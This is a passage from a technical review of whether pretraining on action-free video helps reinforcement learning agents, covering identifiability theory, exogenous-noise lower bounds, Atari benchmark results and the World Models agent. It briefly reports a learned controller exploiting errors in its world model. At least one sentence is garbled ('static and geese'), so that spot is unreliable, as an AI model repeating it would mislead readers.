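A further assumption is realizability, which means that some encoder in the available class Φ and some predictor in the class F together give the true probability of every future frame. This is usually a mild requirement for large networks, but squared-error predictors fail it whenever the future is uncertain, because they output only an average. Misra and colleagues prove their theorem for predictors that output probabilities, but use squared error in their experiments.

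Finally, any two states must lead to different futures in the recordings. The size of the difference is the margin:

β = the smallest value, over all pairs of states s₁ ≠ s₂, of the distance between P(x′ | s₁, k) and P(x′ | s₂, k), averaged over k

Here x′ is the frame k steps later, and the distance (total variation) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The margin must be above zero. This holds in a maze if, for any two places, there is a third that players can reach in k steps from only one of them. The margin can be zero for a lamp that players switch at random half the time, because the lamp's present state then gives no information about its next one. Storing the lamp's state doesn't improve prediction, though a later task may depend on it.

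### What the guarantee gives an agent

Forward prediction recovers the latent states under these assumptions. Training looks for the encoder φ and predictor f with the highest average value of ln f(x′ | φ(x), k), the log-probability of a later frame given the code of the present one. Apart from the sign and the unit, this is the code length of the later frame, so the theorem concerns a pure compression objective. The encoder may use only S different codes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained encoder φ̂ then satisfies, for every state s,

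P( φ̂(x) = α(s) | φ*(x) = s ) ≥ 1 − (4·S³·H² / (η²·β)) · √( ln(|F|·|Φ|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of videos, |F| and |Φ| are the sizes of the two classes, and α is a relabelling, since video can't reveal which number somebody gave to which state. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as many videos halve it.

Misra and colleagues then freeze the encoder and run any efficient table-based RL algorithm on its codes. With enough video, the resulting policy comes within a chosen tolerance ε of the best possible reward:

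V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε

After pretraining on video, the agent needs about as many episodes as it would if the game's S states were visible from the start, regardless of the number of possible encoders, |Φ|. Without pretraining, the provably efficient algorithms for these games need a number of episodes that grows with ln |Φ|. With pretraining, the amount of video needed grows with ln |Φ| instead. For an encoder with a million 32-bit weights, |Φ| is 2 to the power of 32 million, and ln |Φ| is about 22 million.

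This supports the strict hypothesis, because the objective is plain prediction and the agent then needs less play, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the agent gains no new ability. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey of such results, describes an algorithm called HOMER that learns the encoder from the agent's own play, also with polynomial complexity.

The formula is also far too loose to plan an experiment with. For ten states, ten steps, η = 0.1 and β = 0.5, it requires more than 10¹⁹ videos to guarantee 99 per cent accuracy. S can also be enormous. Breakout has 108 bricks, each present or gone, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁸ combinations, not counting the positions of the ball and paddle. A table would need a separate entry for each of them. A neural network can treat similar walls alike, but the theorem does not cover that kind of generalisation.

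Temporal contrastive learning gets the same guarantee with a margin of its own, β_temp. Misra and colleagues prove that

(η² / 4H²) · β ≤ β_temp ≤ β

so the contrastive margin is never larger than the one for forward prediction and may be much smaller, which means more video. On the other hand, a contrastive model only has to judge whether a pair of frames is real, and a simpler class of networks may be enough for that. Neither method comes out ahead in general.

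Misra and colleagues leave open whether a comparable guarantee exists for autoencoders, and a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a 4-pixel ball is in one of two places, a 100-pixel panel turns on or off at random in every frame, and the encoder has only two codes. Storing the ball's place reduces the squared error by 2, while storing the panel's state reduces it by 25, so the autoencoder stores the panel's state. A forward predictor gains nothing from storing it because the panel's current state does not help predict its next one.

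### Nine mazes and a row of lamps

Observation alone can fail when the noise has a pattern. Misra and colleagues imagine a screen with N × N identical mazes. The agent controls a figure in one of them, and other players control the figures in the rest. If the video came with the agent's actions, the right maze would be easy to find, because its figure would turn left whenever the agent chose left. Without the actions, a model can't tell which maze is the agent's.

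If there are nine mazes with ten possible positions in each, an encoder that keeps only the maze the agent controls needs 10 codes, or about 3.3 bits. An encoder that must work whichever maze the agent turns out to control needs 10⁹ codes, or about 30 bits. A table-based agent would need a billion frames to visit each code once, five times the 200 million that Atari researchers commonly allow. Each additional maze multiplies the number of codes, and therefore frames, by ten.

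The proof of the lower bound uses an even simpler game, a row of d lamps, each on or off at random. The agent's only choice that matters is whether to switch one particular lamp, and it earns a reward of 1 if that lamp is on afterwards. In the recordings, the player switches this lamp a third of the time, and the other lamps switch by themselves at the same rate. The videos therefore have the same distribution whichever lamp the player controls, so no number of them can reveal which one it is. Yet the recordings cover every state, the player ignores the noise, and the margin is 1/3.

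An encoder with fewer than 2ᵈ codes has to give the same code to some rows that differ. If they differ in the controlled lamp, the agent can't tell whether to switch it. Misra and colleagues turn this into a general statement. For any ε between 0 and 1, and any encoder trained on video that has at most

L = 2^(1/(4ε) − 1)

codes, there is a game in which the agent ends up more than ε below the best possible reward. This holds however many videos the encoder trained on and however many episodes the agent plays. With ε = 0.01, the game has 25 lamps, and about 17 million codes are not enough. Two codes would do if one knew which lamp to watch.

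A loss of 0.01 is small, but the proof guarantees that figure for the best encoder of that size, and other encoders can do worse. An encoder with two codes that record a single lamp is useful in one of the 25 possible games. In the other 24, the agent has to guess and earns 0.5 on average instead of 1.

If every lamp switches half the time instead of a third, the noise no longer has a pattern, but the margin drops to zero and the encoder needs just as many codes. So the absence of patterned noise is not enough. Storing the state must also improve prediction on the recordings.

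### Where the bound should not bite

The bound applies to compact encoders, but a typical encoder outputs hundreds of numbers and can easily hold 30 bits. If nine of those numbers each encoded one of the nine positions, an agent could make a few moves and see which number changed in response. The training objective doesn't ensure this arrangement, though, and real backgrounds contain far more than 30 bits.

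The bound also assumes a frozen encoder, so the agent observes the game only through the codes. If the encoder's weights can change during reward training, the agent can in principle learn to encode the lamp that pretraining left out. Learning this takes extra play, which reduces the amount of play that pretraining was supposed to save.

Finally, it is a worst-case result. In the lamp game, the controlled lamp is no easier to predict than any other. Misra and colleagues expect video pretraining to work when the agent's state is more useful for predicting the next frame than any other information of the same size. They give 3D games as a likely case, because the player's actions usually explain most of the change on the screen. Breakout is less favourable, since the ball and paddle cover few pixels.

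In a second constructed example, what the encoder keeps depends on how many pixels copy the noise. The state and the noise are each a single bit, and both flip at every step of the recordings. The screen has m pixels, of which l copy the noise and the rest copy the state, each with 80 per cent accuracy. The encoder can store only one bit. Forward prediction has a loss of 0.69 + 0.193·l if the encoder keeps the state and 0.69 + 0.193·(m − l) if it keeps the noise. With 100 pixels, 10 of them copying the noise, the losses are 2.6 and 18.1, so the encoder keeps the state. With 60 copying the noise, the losses are 12.3 and 8.4, so it keeps the noise.

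An encoder that keeps the noise bit has the same contrastive loss as one that keeps the other bit, even if just one pixel copies the noise, because either bit separates real pairs from false ones equally well. Which bit the encoder keeps therefore depends on which is easier to learn.

### Ten moving diamonds

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions in three small games. In GridWorld, an agent on a 12 × 12 grid sees only its surroundings and has 12 steps to reach a key. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. The other two run in ViZDoom, a research version of Doom. In one, the player must shoot a single monster on the far side of a room, and in the other, it must shoot a variety of monsters. The recordings came from trained agents and from random walks in the same games.

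To add exogenous noise, the team drew ten coloured diamonds over every frame. Each diamond had a random colour and starting position in each episode and moved along a fixed path. The team trained an encoder on the videos, froze it, and trained a policy on its output with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RL algorithm.

The comparison method, ACRO, sees the recorded actions. It trains the encoder to predict the action from a frame's representation and a later frame, by maximising

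ln p(aₕ | φ(xₕ), xₕ₊ₖ)

The diamonds don't help to predict the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to store them. ACRO serves much the same purpose as an oracle but receives no rewards.

Without diamonds, forward prediction and contrastive learning both produced encoders that PPO used to learn the games. The GridWorld result came from a version that restricts the representation to a limited set of codes. The autoencoder did well in ViZDoom but not in GridWorld.

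With diamonds, contrastive learning failed completely. Forward prediction still allowed the agent to learn, although its performance in GridWorld was much lower. The team trained decoders to reconstruct images from the frozen representations. The images from forward prediction still showed the important parts of the scene, while those from contrastive learning mostly showed the diamonds. Misra and colleagues suggest that the contrastive model could tell real pairs from false ones by the diamonds' predictable movement alone, as in the one-bit example.

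Forward prediction also got much worse when the diamonds were larger or more numerous. ACRO lost much less and was the best method throughout. When the diamonds instead took new random positions and colours in every GridWorld frame, forward prediction got only a little worse, which fits the difference between static and geese.

These results show that the failure also happens outside a game designed to produce it. They are not evidence of an exponential gap, because showing one would require testing a much larger range of noise levels. Each result averages only three runs, and the videos came from the game the agent later played, which is the easiest kind of transfer.

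### Newer theory

The lower bound also applies to methods that infer codes for the missing actions from video, and newer work shows that these methods can fail in much more ordinary cases. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the example of a clip in which a gripper pushes a block while the camera pans and a windmill turns. Only the push is the agent's action, but all three movements help to reconstruct the next frame.

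For linear models, *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) shows that the inferred codes keep the directions in which frames change most, whether the agent or the background causes the change. With no background noise and a code of the right size, they recover the true action. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the background can vary in every direction, every optimal solution of the linear model encodes some of that variation. The paper also separates the strength of the noise into two factors, how often the background changes and how much a change alters the representation. Researchers can reduce the second by choosing an encoder that responds weakly to backgrounds.

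*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) avoids the bound by adding information. It uses videos from two players who behave differently. In the nine-maze game, eight mazes would change in the same way in both sets of videos, and only the controlled one would differ. The paper's algorithm, CRAFT, trains a model to estimate, from two successive frames, the odds that they came from player A rather than player B. Frame pairs that show the same change of state get about the same odds, so they form clusters. CRAFT starts from the state in which every episode begins and uses these clusters to separate the states one step at a time.

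The number of videos CRAFT needs grows with 1/α⁴, where α measures how differently the players behave, and does not depend on the amount of noise. Halving α can therefore require 16 times as many videos. One simulated test had 30 steps and 128 binary signals per frame, with decoy signals that separated the players about as well as the true state did. CRAFT's encoders were 86.4 per cent accurate with 500 videos per player, 97.7 per cent with 1,000 and over 99.9 per cent with 5,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of a simpler method, which chose the signals that best told the players apart, fell from 87.4 to 82.1 per cent.

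Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, explains the idea with a television that changes channel. From the video alone, nobody can tell whether the set is faulty or someone out of view is using a remote control. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, a fault is the natural explanation. If it changes more often for some viewers, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, their choices must be involved.

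Schur proves that watching sufficiently varied viewers is enough to recover both the hidden actions and their effects, except for the actions' names. The condition is demanding because, with two actions, it requires that in every situation one viewer always presses the button and another never does. If one viewer's channel changes 10 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent, Schur's method picks the least extreme explanation, which is that the channel changes 50 per cent of the time when the button is pressed and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. But the button might always work and the channel never change by itself, with the two viewers pressing the button 10 and 50 per cent of the time.

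Variation within one player's behaviour matters too. Lachapelle's *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) points out that if an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the next frame can be predicted without any action code, even if there is no noise. Training then does not push the code to carry useful information.

CRAFT and Schur's method both need the background to behave the same way for all players. Ordinary game streams can break this condition. If each stream shows the streamer's face in a corner of the screen, the faces differ between streamers far more reliably than their play does, so a method that looks for differences between players may treat the face as something the player controls in the game. Levine and colleagues raise another problem with the noise-free assumption. Experts may react to something they can't control because it matters for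 their reward, and an encoder should then keep it.

An assumption about appearance can also replace action labels. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) train the representation to identify which of several neighbouring frames it came from, assuming that the background looks much the same in all of them while the agent's pose changes. In simulated control tasks with video backgrounds, their method recovered actions nearly as accurately as an earlier one that used 32,000 action labels. The method would not help with nine mazes, where all the figures change in the same way.

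Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*, consider an agent that has recordings without actions and can also play. If it can restart the game from any state, it can match the best policy that the recordings cover. An Atari emulator allows this because it can save and reload any moment of a game, but a robot in a kitchen can't do the same. If the agent can only restart from the beginning, they find evidence that the problem is hard unless the recordings could have come from a policy of the kind the agent is learning.

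## Carrying over the visual encoder: evidence from Atari

The proofs don't show how often ordinary training on ordinary games produces a useful encoder. Many researchers have studied this in Atari games, usually by reusing the encoder in the simplest way. After pretraining, they replace the decoder or predictor with a new head, a few untrained layers that turn the representation into a policy or into a value for each action. They then train the head on reward and either freeze the encoder or fine-tune it.

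In an early attempt, the master's thesis *Visual Pretraining for Deep Q-Learning* (2016) trained autoencoders on several datasets and copied their weights into a DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that learns the value of each action from the screen. The agents generally scored lower with pretraining than without it, whichever dataset was used. The most likely cause was that the autoencoders often failed to reconstruct small moving objects, as expected from the arithmetic for Breakout's ball. Pretraining also left the weights larger than the DQN's settings were suited to, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

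### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each chosen action lasts four frames, so an agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play. The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. In the older setting, which *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still uses, agents play 200 million frames. That paper also reports the area under the learning curve. This area is larger for agents that learn quickly, so it can show a head start that doesn't appear in the final scores.

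Researchers usually report human-normalised scores:

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Breakout of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a professional human player. An agent that earns 16.1 points therefore has a normalised score of 0.5.

A single game can strongly affect the mean score over the 26 games. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model as it plays, scores 82 in Boxing, where the human reference is 12.1. This gives a normalised score of 6.8, which contributes 0.26 to DreamerV3's mean of 1.25. Many papers therefore report the median across games, or the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the highest and lowest quarter of all runs and averages the rest.

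Agents that train from scratch have become much better at this benchmark. In the same comparison, Rainbow, an improved DQN, has a mean of 0.54, and the best agent without a world model has 0.93. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports an IQM of 0.84 for BBF, the agent Carmack set as the standard for his benchmark. Five BBF networks that average their value estimates reached 0.96. BBF does better still if it trains more often on each step of play.

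BBF is also trained to predict the representations of its own future observations. So even an agent that starts from scratch gets some benefit from prediction during its own two hours of play, and pretraining on someone else's recordings helps only if it adds to that benefit.

### Matching frames across time

*Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), which uses neither actions nor rewards. Each training pair consists of an observation and another from k steps later in the same recording, with both images randomly shifted by a few pixels. An encoder and a linear layer turn the earlier image into a short code cₜ. A small network h predicts the later code as pₜ = cₜ + h(cₜ), while a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the actual one, cₜ₊ₖ. The loss is the temporal contrastive loss,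 with similarity score s = pₜ·W·cₜ₊ₖ, where W is a learned matrix. The decoys are the later codes of the other pairs in the batch. The agent receives only the encoder.

In their first experiments, Stooke and colleagues trained the encoder with ATC on the agent's own recent play, while the policy trained on reward. These experiments test whether an encoder needs reward, although the data is not passive. They used Atari, the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies that balance, walk or reach) and the 3D mazes and laser-tag arenas of DeepMind Lab. The ATC encoder roughly matched or beat end-to-end RL, in which reward trains the whole network, in all six control tasks and in both kinds of 3D level. In one of the mazes, however, it did so only when ATC trained more often on scenes that led to reward, so reward still had some influence on the encoder. On Atari, it did about as well as end-to-end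 RL in five of eight games and fell behind most clearly in Breakout and Space Invaders. In several games, including Space Invaders, it helped to pretrain the encoder with ATC on 100,000 transitions of random play and then train it with reward.

The frozen-encoder experiments come closer to the two-stage test. Stooke and colleagues pretrained an encoder on recordings of partly trained agents, froze it and trained a new policy on reward. ATC beat end-to-end RL in three of four Atari games. In Gravitar and Breakout, no other pretraining method matched end-to-end RL. That includes an autoencoder that reconstructs a slightly later frame, which is the closest of these methods to pure compression, and an inverse dynamics model, even though it was also trained on the recorded actions. So the result supports the weak hypothesis more than the strict one.

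The choice of decoys mattered in Breakout, as it did for the encoders that ignored everything that moved. Agents learned Breakout much better when the decoys included neighbouring moments from the same game. One poorly performing encoder relied heavily on the paddle to tell frames apart, while the best one focused near the ball, as did an encoder trained on reward. Most ATC encoders picked the right frame out of hundreds more than 90 per cent of the time, but this accuracy was not strongly related to how well agents later learned. Randomly shifting the images often lowered the accuracy but raised the game scores.

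The encoders did not transfer well from one Atari game to another. Stooke and colleagues trained an encoder on seven games and tested it on the eighth, and on most held-out games it scored lower than an encoder trained on that game. The scores were still well above those with a frozen random encoder. Transfer worked better in the control suite, where an encoder trained on four tasks matched or beat end-to-end RL on four others.

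### The same test with recorded actions

Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested ATC on Atari 100k and compared it with their method, SGI. SGI does not train on passive data, because it receives the recorded actions, though not the rewards. Its name comes from its three objectives: S predicts the representations of future observations from the current observation and the actions, G learns which actions lead to a chosen goal observation, using made-up rewards for reaching it, and I trains an inverse dynamics model.

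The recordings came from the game the agent would later play. The table gives the median and mean human-normalised scores over the 26 games after 100,000 steps of reward training. An agent with SGI's network and no pretraining had a median of 0.343 and a mean of 0.565.

| Source of the recordings | ATC: median, mean | SGI: median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.191, 0.472 | 0.326, 0.888 |
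| An agent that explores out of curiosity | 0.237, 0.462 | 0.456, 0.838 |
| DQN agents early in training | 0.219, 0.587 | 0.589, 1.144 |
| DQN agents throughout training | 0.204, 0.780 | 0.679, 1.149 |

ATC's median was below the unpretrained agent's for every kind of recording. Its mean was higher for the two DQN datasets, which indicates large gains in a few games. Schwarzer and colleagues wrote their own version of ATC, so some of the shortfall may come from its settings. Still, the results were much worse than those of Stooke and colleagues, and one difference is that the earlier experiments allowed much more play.

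SGI did much better, but its advantage depended on the recorded actions. With objective S alone, the median score was 0.009, because the encoder gave nearly the same representation to different observations. Objective G alone had a similar problem and reached 0.060. The inverse dynamics model alone reached 0.411, and every combination that included it beat the unpretrained agent. Pretraining the network to copy the recorded actions gave 0.548.

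SGI's scores also depended on the network. With the small three-layer network common in Atari research, SGI had a median of 0.423, barely above the 0.415 of SPR, a similar agent without pretraining. A larger network and six million recorded transitions, about four and a half days of play, raised the median to 0.753. Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the learning rate of the pretrained layers during reward training, because training on reward can quickly damage what those layers have learned.

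### Fifty games and one network

ATC and SGI differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Atari-PB, that keeps the network and the recordings the same and changes the objective. The network, a 50-layer image network called ResNet-50, receives four successive greyscale frames at a time, so even the objectives that work on single inputs have some information about motion.

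The recordings come from DQN agents. Kim and colleagues took 10,000 transitions from each of the first ten checkpoints of two training runs, which gives 200,000 transitions per game and 10 million over 50 games. They sorted the objectives by the data they use:

- Images only. MAE fills in hidden parts of an input, and CURL learns to match two altered copies of the same input.
- Video. ATC works as above, R3M adds frames from the more distant future as decoys, and SiamMAE fills in hidden parts of a later frame with the help of an earlier one.
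- Video with actions. BC copies the recorded action, SPR predicts future representations, and IDM is an inverse dynamics model.
- Video with actions and rewards. DT predicts actions from the return that followed them, and CQL-M and CQL-D are two versions of a method that learns action values from recordings.

The last group is the oracle in the two-stage test. Kim and colleagues did not include objectives designed for YouTube recordings of Atari play, or FICC, which infers the missing actions from video.

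After pretraining, they froze the ResNet-50 and trained new layers on top of it, separately for each game. They tested the encoder on the same 50 games, on ten unseen games of similar kinds, such as Pong and Seaquest, and on five very different ones, such as Othello and Basic Math. The frozen network outputs 2,048 maps of 6 × 6 numbers, or 73,728 numbers, while the four input frames contain 28,224. A poor result is therefore unlikely to mean that the output was too small to hold the information in the frames.

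The new layers learned either by behaviour cloning, copying an expert from 50,000 labelled frames, or by online RL, using the Rainbow algorithm for 50,000 steps, half the Atari 100k allowance. The table gives interquartile means over three runs per game. For the same and similar games, 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a fully trained DQN. For the very different games, 1 is the score of Rainbow after two million steps.

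| Objective | Cloning: same games | Cloning: similar | Cloning: very different | RL: same games | RL: similar | RL: very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen random weights) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| MAE (images) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CURL (images) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| ATC (video) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
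| SiamMAE (video) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| R3M (video) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| BC (actions) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| SPR (actions) | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| IDM (actions) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| DT (actions, rewards) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| CQL-M (actions, rewards) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
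| CQL-D (actions, rewards) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning is closer to a probe than to reinforcement learning, because the new layers get the right answer for every frame. Video pretraining did well here. On the same games, the three video objectives averaged 0.19, compared with about zero for a frozen random encoder, 0.25 for the objectives with actions and 0.31 for those with actions and rewards. On the very different games the order reversed, with averages of 0.51 for video, 0.46 for the objectives with actions and 0.43 for those with actions and rewards.

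Kim and colleagues conclude that general knowledge, such as where objects are and how they move, transfers widely, while knowledge of a particular task helps mainly in similar games. Heat maps of the frozen networks fit this explanation. In Space Invaders, the networks pretrained with BC or CQL-D concentrated on the player's ship, but the one pretrained with ATC did not.

### Learning from reward

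Only the online RL scores test the hypothesis directly, and they are much less favourable to video. On the same 50 games, a frozen random encoder scored 0.05, the video encoders scored 0.07 to 0.12, and the two CQL encoders scored 0.19. The recordings therefore contained useful information that the agent did not get from the video encoders.

On the ten similar games, the video encoders scored 0.13 to 0.15, almost twice the random encoder's 0.08 and not far below CQL. In Pong, for example, the agent with a frozen random encoder lost by an average of 20.2 points, about as badly as random play. It lost by about 12 with ATC or R3M, which were trained only on other games, and won by 2.8 with the BC encoder. In Space Invaders, however, which was in the pretraining set, all three video encoders scored below the frozen random one.

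The advantage of video on very different games also disappears. The three groups that learn from video, with or without actions and rewards, all average about 0.1, so the finding that video generalises best depends on behaviour cloning. Even the 0.1 is unreliable, because it comes from five games in which the agents had barely begun to learn. In Klax, a tile-stacking game, the best encoder scored 13 points, compared with 2,125 for the Rainbow reference.

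Scores in the two tests were strongly correlated on the same games (0.85), but less so on similar games (0.61) and very different ones (0.63). A correlation of 0.6 means that one score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Kim and colleagues also varied the size and quality of the pretraining data, but measured the effects only with cloning.

The comparison with training from scratch is the weakest part of the evidence. Kim and colleagues write that the frozen video encoders slightly beat end-to-end training from scratch. They also note that, in online RL, an old three-layer network trained from scratch often beat the ResNet-50, which suggests that the large network is a poor baseline with so little gameplay. As a rough guide to what a better-tuned agent can do from scratch, Rainbow scores 28 in Boxing and 14 in Breakout in *NASDAQ*, while the best video encoder in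 Atari-PB scored 1.9 and 7.0. However, the set-ups differ, and Rainbow had twice as many steps.

Small objects were a problem here too. In Atari-PB, objectives that reconstruct masked parts of the image did worse than CURL and ATC in games with tiny objects and better in games with large ones. A mask can completely hide an object of one or two pixels. In Breakout, the agent scored 3.3 with the SiamMAE encoder, 6.5 with ATC and 33.4 with CQL-M. Squared error is not the only obstacle, because ATC doesn't reconstruct pixels and still did far worse than CQL-M, which learns from rewards.

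The video objectives used no actions or rewards, but the video came from agents that had learned from reward. Where those agents went and what they shot at or avoided determined which scenes the encoder saw, which probably makes the recordings more useful than footage of random play. Schwarzer and colleagues found that, across all their games and datasets, agents learned better after pretraining on recordings of players that had collected more reward. Their method used the actions, so the size of this effect for pure video is uncertain.

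### Reading the game state from an encoder

Several teams have tried to judge Atari encoders without running any reinforcement learning, usually by training a linear probe to predict game variables such as the positions of objects and the score. *Pretrained Encoders are All You Need* (Khan, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions and never specially trained on Atari. The probe received CLIP's codes for the whole frame, its four quarters and sixteen smaller squares, 21 in all. On average, it predicted the game state 5 per cent better than probes using the best encoders trained on Atari recordings.

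This is less impressive than it sounds, because 21 codes of 512 numbers total 10,752 numbers, more than the 7,056 pixels in a standard Atari frame. With a single code for the whole frame, CLIP did worse than the Atari encoders but better than an autoencoder trained on Atari. Khan and colleagues did not train any agents.

On Atari, too, good probe scores do not guarantee good agents. ST-DIM, a contrastive method, had the highest probe scores in most games of the benchmark that Khan and colleagues used. But when Stooke and colleagues froze its encoder and trained agents on it, it was among the methods that did worse than end-to-end RL in Gravitar and Breakout.

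Probes for information closer to the task seem to be better predictors of later RL performance. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained linear layers on frozen features to predict whether a frame brings a reward and which action an expert would take. Across many pretraining variants on nine Atari games, those with better reward predictions tended to produce agents with higher scores (p < 0.001). The pretraining used recorded actions, so the study supports using these probes but is not evidence for passive learning.

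### Photographs and other people's videos

Carmack's plan would have the agent learn from ordinary television, which looks nothing like Atari. Pretraining on photographs is one way to test whether such a large change in appearance matters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pretrained an image network on about 130,000 ImageNet photographs by training it to match altered copies of the same picture. It then froze the network's first three layers and trained the last one along with DreamerV3.

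On three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the pretrained agent's average score after 100,000 steps was 837, compared with 459 for ordinary DreamerV3. After 500,000 steps the scores were 883 and 749, so pretraining helped mostly early on. In four Atari games, the pretrained agent did as well as DreamerV3 or better. In Boxing it did slightly worse, and a network that started from random weights adapted better to the game. The paper attributes this to ImageNet training, which teaches a network to classify a single object, whereas Boxing has two fighters, and the agent tended to overlook its opponent. Carmack's failure with ImageNet features may have had a similar cause.

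Natural video has not solved this problem either. *IPR-1* (2025) compares three versions of an encoder for a world model of video games. A frozen V-JEPA 2, pretrained on a huge collection of internet video, gave the worst predictions. Fine-tuning it on game video helped somewhat, but an encoder of the same size trained from scratch on game video did best. The experiment measured prediction accuracy, not game scores, but it still counts against the television plan, because pretraining on real scenes did not make up for the lack of training on games.

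### A rising bar

Much of the apparent value of pretraining came from comparison with agents weaker than today's. SGI's pretraining on three million transitions, with actions, doubled the mean score of the same network from 0.565 to 1.149. DreamerV3 now reaches 1.25 without any recordings. The largest version of SGI still has a higher mean, 1.598, but it used six million transitions from agents that had learned the same games. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not try a pretrained encoder in BBF, so it remains open whether one would improve an agent that already learns this quickly.

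Recent results on robots are also discouraging for general-purpose encoders. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several encoders on 18 simulated robot-arm tasks. One was trained with a time-contrastive objective on demonstrations of the task, another was trained to imitate the demonstrations, and a third was DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels on 142 million pictures. None gave more than a small improvement over random starting weights.

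An encoder pretrained on the same demonstrations to predict the value of actions cut the interaction needed by about half and raised the average success rate from 81.0 to 91.7 per cent, but it also used the recorded actions and rewards. The comparison is a little unfair to passive learning, because the time-contrastive encoder learned from only a small set of demonstrations, and DINOv2 was trained on many images but no video.

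## Carrying over a predictive model of the world

A model trained to predict video learns how things move as well as how they look. Most of the Atari experiments kept only the pretrained encoder and deleted the predictor before reward training began, so the agent lost part of what pretraining had produced.

The simplest way to reuse the predictor is to feed its internal state, which usually tracks velocity as well as position, to the policy as extra features. The agent can also use the predictor as a simulator and practise there without using up real play, or it can plan by trying out possible actions in the model and taking the one with the best predicted result. Practice and planning need a model that responds to actions, but passive data doesn't include actions. These methods therefore have to add them at some point, and they differ a lot in how much they learn before that.

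### V, M and C

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent from three parts. V, for vision, is an autoencoder that compresses each frame into a short code z. M, for memory, is a recurrent network that takes the current code and the action and predicts the next code. It outputs a probability distribution, P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), where hₜ is its internal memory, because the same situation can continue in different ways. C, the controller, is a single linear layer that computes the action from the code and the memory:

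aₜ = W·[zₜ, hₜ] + b

The first test was CarRacing, in which a car seen from above has to cover a randomly generated track as fast as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving. V learned to rebuild each frame from a code of 32 numbers, and M learned to predict the codes. V has 4.3 million weights, M has 420,000 and C has 867. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned C, the only part trained using the reward, by trying many variants of its weights and moving towards those that scored best.

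The game counts as solved at an average of 900 points over 100 tracks. With V alone, C averaged 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. An extra layer in C raised the average to 788. Adding M's memory to the linear C instead raised it from 632 to 906 and reduced the standard deviation from 251 to 21. Earlier deep RL agents had scored between 343 and 652.

Only V is a passive model here, because M needs the recorded actions. Some of M's contribution may not depend on those actions, since a predictor without them could also learn to track the car's speed, but the comparison doesn't include such a predictor. The experiment also doesn't test sample efficiency, because the agent had to play 10,000 episodes to collect the recordings.

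In the second test, a VizDoom scenario called Take Cover, the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. This time M also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame, which amounts to predicting the reward. M could therefore replace the game completely, and C could train entirely inside M's predictions. C then survived about 1,100 steps in the real game, where 750 counts as solved.

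In early runs, C exploited M's errors by moving in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making M's predictions more random, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, C survived 2,086 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than random play (210). At 1.15 it survived 918 imagined steps and 1,092 real ones, and at 1.3 the real score fell to 753. Choosing the best temperature requires testing in the real game, so practice in M doesn't entirely replace real play.

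### Adding the actions after pretraining

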